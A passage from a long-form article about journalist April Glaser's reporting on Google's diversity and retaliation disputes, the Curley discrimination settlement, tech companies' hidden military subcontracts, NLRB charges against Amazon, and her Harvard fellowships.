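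The inference is more persuasive as a point about incentives. An employee who criticises AI from inside a company still has a manager who writes their reviews. If staff see that complaining about a manager leads to a lost promotion, they may also keep quiet about a dangerous product. This could happen even if different people handle the two kinds of complaint. However, such silence would be hard for a reporter to document, and these stories include no measure of it.

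Gebru's case connects the two subjects most directly, because she was fighting over her paper and over the treatment of women and Black employees at the same time. Because the disputes overlapped, it is impossible to tell from her case which one she lost her job over. Gebru said she was still trying to work this out and did not think it was "just about this paper".

In the same interview, three months before NBC's report on medical leave, Gebru said she could not understand how anyone still expected technology companies to "self-regulate on DEI or ethics or whatever it is". But she did not want them to stop doing ethics research. She asked for more independent research, outside oversight, and labor and whistleblower protection for researchers who stay. She also said universities have the same racist and sexist culture, so moving the research there would not be enough.

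None of the outlets that summarised NBC's stories attributes this conclusion to Glaser. She had come closest to it in her 2019 Slate article on Google's speech rules, where she tentatively compared the harm to workers with the harm to users. The March 2021 story nonetheless treated an AI researcher's conflict with Google as one of many cases in which an employee complained and suffered for it.

### Curley's lawsuit and the end of the hiring goals

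Curley sued Google in federal court in March 2022. *Not 'Googly' enough* (Nayak, 2022) credits Reuters with first reporting the complaint. Curley alleged that Google hired few Black people, steered them into lower-level jobs, paid them less and denied them advancement. Google's own figures partly supported her case but also showed progress. Black people, including those of more than one race, made up 8.8 percent of its US hires in its 2021 diversity report, up from 5.5 percent a year earlier. However, attrition had risen more among Black women than in any other group.

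The case became a class action for more than 4,000 current and former Black employees in California and New York. According to Courthouse News' *Black Google workers one step closer to $50 million settlement* (2025), the two sides exchanged workforce data, hired experts and agreed in March 2025 to settle for $50 million. The court gave final approval in May 2026. According to Berg's *Google Workers' Attys Get $12.5M In Race Bias Deal Final OK* (2026), the lawyers received $12.5 million of the fund. That leaves less than $9,400 per person on average if everyone claims, though actual payments depend on a review of each claim.

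The suit also accused Google of retaliating against employees and failing to investigate their complaints, much as NBC's sources had said. The settlement does not establish that those sources were right. *Notice of Class Action, Proposed Settlement Agreement, and Final Approval Hearing*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, states that the court had made no findings of fault and that Google denied every allegation. Some of the other terms are modest. Google agreed to "continue its practice" of checking pay for unexplained racial differences before it sets salaries, and not to force employment disputes into private arbitration through August 2026, about three months after the final approval. The Associated Press report *Google settles racial discrimination lawsuit for US$50mil*, published in The Star (2026), placed the suit and Gebru's case among years of complaints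 from Black employees.

By then Google had dropped its hiring goals. In February 2025, its head of personnel, Fiona Cicconi, told staff that "in the future we will no longer have aspirational goals", according to *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star. Google sells cloud services to the federal government, and President Trump had just issued an executive order that threatened federal contractors with penalties over diversity programs the government considered illegal. Google also deleted from its annual report a statement that it was "committed to making diversity, equity, and inclusion part of everything we do". Fortune had quoted the same words in December 2020 to contrast them with Google's record.

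Liedtke reports that Black people's share of Google's leadership rose from 2.6 percent in 2020 to 5.1 percent in 2024, while Hispanic people's share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent. Melonie Parker had disputed the claims in Glaser's first Google report as the company's chief diversity officer. In March 2025, she said Google was "updating" training that contained diversity material, according to AfroTech.

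Google's 2025 decision makes the 2020 allegation by Glaser's sources somewhat more believable but does not confirm it. The decision shows that Google will change its diversity programs under political pressure. But that pressure was a public order backed by financial penalties, and Google cited it openly, whereas the sources had described a quiet retreat from possible criticism. Google had also expanded its diversity hiring in between.

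Google did not publish a diversity report in 2025, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), citing Wired. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, voted to end the demographic reporting it had required of large companies since 1966, Olson (2026) reported in Fortune. Having less public data will make it harder to check the accounts of employees like Curley against a company's numbers.

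## Military contracts, Amazon workers and the move to Harvard

On 8 July 2020, two months after her first story on Google's diversity programs, Glaser reported on technology companies' sales to the military, the issue that had set off the Google protests in 2018. Kalbag, who posted an excerpt of the NBC story, names her as its author. The story drew on research by Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit that Jack Poulson runs. Poulson had been a senior research scientist at Google and left in 2018 in protest at its work on a search engine for China, according to *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (Stewart, 2020).

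Tech Inquiry found thousands of previously unreported deals that gave the Defense Department and federal law enforcement agencies technology from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. The agencies included the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Bureau of Prisons, according to beSpacific's *Thousands of contracts highlight quiet ties between Big Tech and U.S. military*, which reprints the opening of Glaser's story.

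After Google, Poulson's former employer, said it would not renew its Project Maven contract, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and some corporate executives attacked the decision as "treasonous" or as part of a dangerous divide between Silicon Valley and the military. Poulson (2020) tested the claim of a divide in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* and concluded that there was no general divide. He first filed freedom of information requests, but the replies were slow and heavily redacted, so he used the government's public database to study contract awards from the start of 2016 to early July 2020.

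### How a subcontract hides a supplier

An agency can buy Amazon's cloud storage through a reseller or a defense contractor. The public record of the award then lists that intermediary as the vendor, and Amazon's name appears only if an official mentioned it in the description of the purchase.

A search by vendor is therefore misleading. Poulson wrote that, judging by direct contracts alone, Microsoft would be the only significant defense contractor among the five biggest technology companies. To find the subcontracts, he searched the descriptions for terms such as "amazon", "aws" and "govcloud", read the results, discarded false matches and estimated how much of each payment reached the company. He kept 6,860 subcontracts for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. Amazon's many cloud deals with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments ran almost entirely through intermediaries.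 One intermediary, JHC Technology, had supplied several million dollars' worth of Amazon's cloud services to the Federal Bureau of Prisons.

Even this search could miss many contracts. Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and Poulson told Stewart that Google's name does not appear in the project's procurement records. A search for "google" would therefore not have found the best-known military AI contract of the period, and it is impossible to know how many others like it are missing.

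Poulson also told Stewart that the arrangement is "purposefully obscured". That is harder to show, because subcontracting has an ordinary commercial use. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* explains that selling to the Pentagon is slow and complicated, and that intermediaries that know the process can sell on behalf of firms that don't. The effect on the supplier's employees is much the same whether or not the arrangement is meant to obscure the supplier's role.

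Employees who object to military work can refuse an assignment, sign a petition or resign, but only if they know the work exists. In *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War*, a newsletter piece for other tech workers, Poulson (2020) described how easily they can be kept from knowing. When he was an academic, the Department of Energy called all its work "stockpile stewardship" rather than weapons development. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the 2018 Google walkout, similarly said in Glaser's story that companies market such projects to their own staff much as they do to the public, for instance by telling them a surveillance program is for disaster relief rather than drone targeting.

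Software makes this worse because it is easy to reuse. According to Breaking Defense, a defense contractor can have commercial code redesigned for a purpose its programmers never intended. An engineer may understand exactly what a program does and still not know who uses it or why. Public records are often little help. Poulson told NBC that the top-level description of a contract tends to look "very vanilla and mundane", a remark quoted in The Independent's *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military*. How a company adapted its product usually comes out only through a freedom of information request.

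### What the counts leave out

Most of the "thousands" of contracts in NBC's headline were for Microsoft products, and only 443 of Microsoft's 6,860 subcontracts were for cloud services. Poulson's search terms included "windows licenses" and "windows server", so a batch of ordinary office software adds as much to the number of contracts as a system that analyses drone video. A small share of the entries were awards that only mentioned the company in their descriptions and were not sales by it. Poulson counted no money for these but kept them in his lists to show why a simple keyword search isn't enough.

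The number of subcontracts is also a poor guide to how much military work a company does. Palantir had 26 and Anduril had none, though both openly seek such work. They sell directly to the government, and Anduril had a direct contract with Customs and Border Protection for surveillance towers, worth up to $250 million. Facebook had 172 subcontracts, yet Poulson listed it with Apple and Twitter as one of the few large companies that seemed to be avoiding major military and police contracts.

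The contracts' dollar value is also hard to determine. When Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract in October 2019, the database listed its "obligated" amount, which the government had legally committed to spend, as $0. Its "potential" value, if the Pentagon took up every option over the following decade, was $10 billion. A related award set a minimum of $1 million. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, so counting the full $10 billion would have greatly overstated Microsoft's total.

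Poulson dealt with this by ranking companies within each agency instead of adding up dollars. He ranked them by each of the three values the database gives for a contract and kept each company's highest rank. IBM, for example, came second, third and nineteenth among Customs and Border Protection's suppliers, so he recorded it as second. He cited a government audit that had found less than one percent of awards fully consistent. His method is a reasonable way to handle such unreliable data, but it makes every company look as influential as the data allow.

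Later writers have tried to estimate totals anyway. DW reported that activist groups that used Tech Inquiry's data in 2021 counted at least $44.5 billion in federal contracts with big technology companies. In a paper for Brown University's Watson Institute, Gonzalez cites an estimate of at least $28 billion in military and intelligence awards to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company between 2018 and 2022, but thinks the real figure is probably much higher because so much is secret.

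Poulson was not neutral. He belonged to the Tech Workers Coalition, which published the newsletter, and wrote there that he regretted staying silent at Google during the Maven protests. But he published his data and annotated lists, so sceptics could check them. They are good enough to support his main argument, that large technology companies were willing to work for the military, because it doesn't depend on an exact total. They are much less useful to an employee who wants to know how the government uses a particular product.

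The main suppliers of military AI are now publicly known, but much about their contracts remains undisclosed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* relies on documents that the outlet sued to obtain, many of them heavily redacted. They concern the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to sign a contract that didn't ban domestic spying and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon agreed with the other three companies to use their tools on classified networks.

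### The charges against Amazon

In 2019, Glaser interviewed an Amazon warehouse worker for Slate, extending her coverage beyond the engineers and office staff who led the Google protests. On 30 March 2021, NBC published a much larger piece by Glaser and Olivia Solon on Amazon's warehouses. They analysed filings with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints about interference with workers' right to organize.

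They found at least 37 charges against Amazon from 20 cities since February 2020, according to *Amazon Workers Detail Disturbing Work Conditions in Complaint* (Chan, 2021). Williams reported in Business Insider that this was more than three times the number for 2019 and over six times the number for 2018, and that Walmart had received eight over roughly the same period.

Workers told NBC that Amazon had interrogated and fired people who organized, and that it enforced rules selectively, including those on offensive language and on social distancing during the pandemic. One worker said Amazon had suspended him for three months for breaking a new rule against staying on site more than 15 minutes after a shift. Another said it had filled his warehouse with anti-union banners and even put a sign over a bathroom stall. Some fired workers said the accusations against them played on racist stereotypes.

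An Amazon spokeswoman, Leah Seay, replied that the company had "zero tolerance for racism or retaliation of any kind". She said that in many cases the people complaining had lost their jobs for behaving inappropriately toward co-workers. Labor experts told NBC that Amazon had also stepped up its monitoring of how fast people packed and sorted items. Seay said the company was tracking the inventory.

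A charge is an allegation that anyone can file with a regional office of the NLRB, whose staff then investigate it. If they find too little evidence, they dismiss the charge unless the worker withdraws it. If they find merit, they first try to get the two sides to settle. If that fails, the agency issues a complaint, its formal accusation against the employer, and a judge hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the board's members in Washington and then to a federal court. Chan and Williams both call the 37 filings "complaints", which in the agency's terms would mean that it had already investigated them and found merit.

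News reports can also make a finding sound more final than it is. Six days after NBC's story, Day (2021) reported in *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* that the agency had found against Amazon for firing Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who worked at its Seattle headquarters and had criticised its treatment of warehouse workers in the pandemic. The finding came from an investigation, and no judge had heard the case. The NLRB had not penalised Amazon and planned to issue a complaint if the two sides did not settle, according to OnLabor's *Today's News & Commentary* (2021). Amazon settled that September.

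Gurley's *Amazon Interrogated Worker Who Led First COVID-19 Strikes, NLRB Says* reports that the agency had also found merit in charges that Amazon illegally retaliated against Chicago workers who went on strike in April 2020 and illegally fired a Staten Island worker who led a protest on his day off. Seay's explanation therefore cannot account for every case, though these findings do not prove the rest of the 37 charges.

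The rise in charges is weaker evidence that Amazon had become more hostile to organizers. The number depends on how many workers organize as well as on how the company treats them. The pandemic gave warehouse workers an urgent reason to protest, and Amazon was hiring rapidly, so charges would probably have risen even if its managers had behaved as before. Walmart had only eight charges although it employs more people, so size does not explain the gap. But Walmart had fought unions for decades, and an analyst told Business Insider that Amazon was following its example. Walmart's low number could mean that it treated organizers better, or that few of its workers were still trying to organize.

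The analysis was most useful for showing the cases together. Regional offices investigate charges separately, so disputes in Minneapolis and New York can each look like a quarrel between one worker and one manager. The NLRB told NBC it was considering whether the allegations called for "a consolidated effort between the regions". *Amazon's Firings of Whistleblowing Workers Violated Labor Law, NLRB Finds* (Weisenfeld, 2021) described this as a possible nationwide investigation.

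Counting only the cases that workers won would also have problems. BuzzFeed News reported that one Amazon worker settled privately and withdrew her charge, so the company faced no official consequences. She thought the agency had done its best but that the case "didn't hurt Amazon at all". A strong charge can end this way without a ruling, and weak charges stay in the count until someone dismisses them.

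### Two fellowships at Harvard

Glaser held two fellowships at the Shorenstein Center, the first while she was still at NBC. The Centre for Investigative Journalism, which hosted her in November 2020 on a panel about facial recognition and algorithms, calls her a 2020 journalist-fellow. According to the Shorenstein Center's page on the first fellowship, she studied new approaches to internet policy and ways to keep users safe online. She also planned to report on how data profiling, algorithmic targeting and weak privacy protections harm particular communities. These subjects are closer to her work at EFF than to her stories about Google and Amazon employees.

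Glaser left NBC later in 2021 and joined the Shorenstein Center's Technology and Social Change Project for the 2021–22 academic year. Joan Donovan, known for her research on online disinformation, led the project. Glaser was a senior internet policy research fellow there, according to Just Tech. Most of the other new fellows worked on disinformation or extremism. One of them, Brandy Zadrozny, kept her job as a senior reporter at NBC News, according to the center. Glaser had also held a fellowship while working at NBC the year before, so the move to Harvard does not by itself explain why she left, and her biographies give no reason.

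Her published work from this second fellowship is hard to trace. Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, has a contributor page for her that lists no articles. Just Tech, a program of the Social Science Research Council, lists her among the external evaluators of applicants for its 2022 fellowship.

Her career since then is unclear. Several biographies still describe her as a reporter at NBC or a fellow at Harvard, but her NBC job ended in 2021, and Donovan herself left Harvard in 2023.
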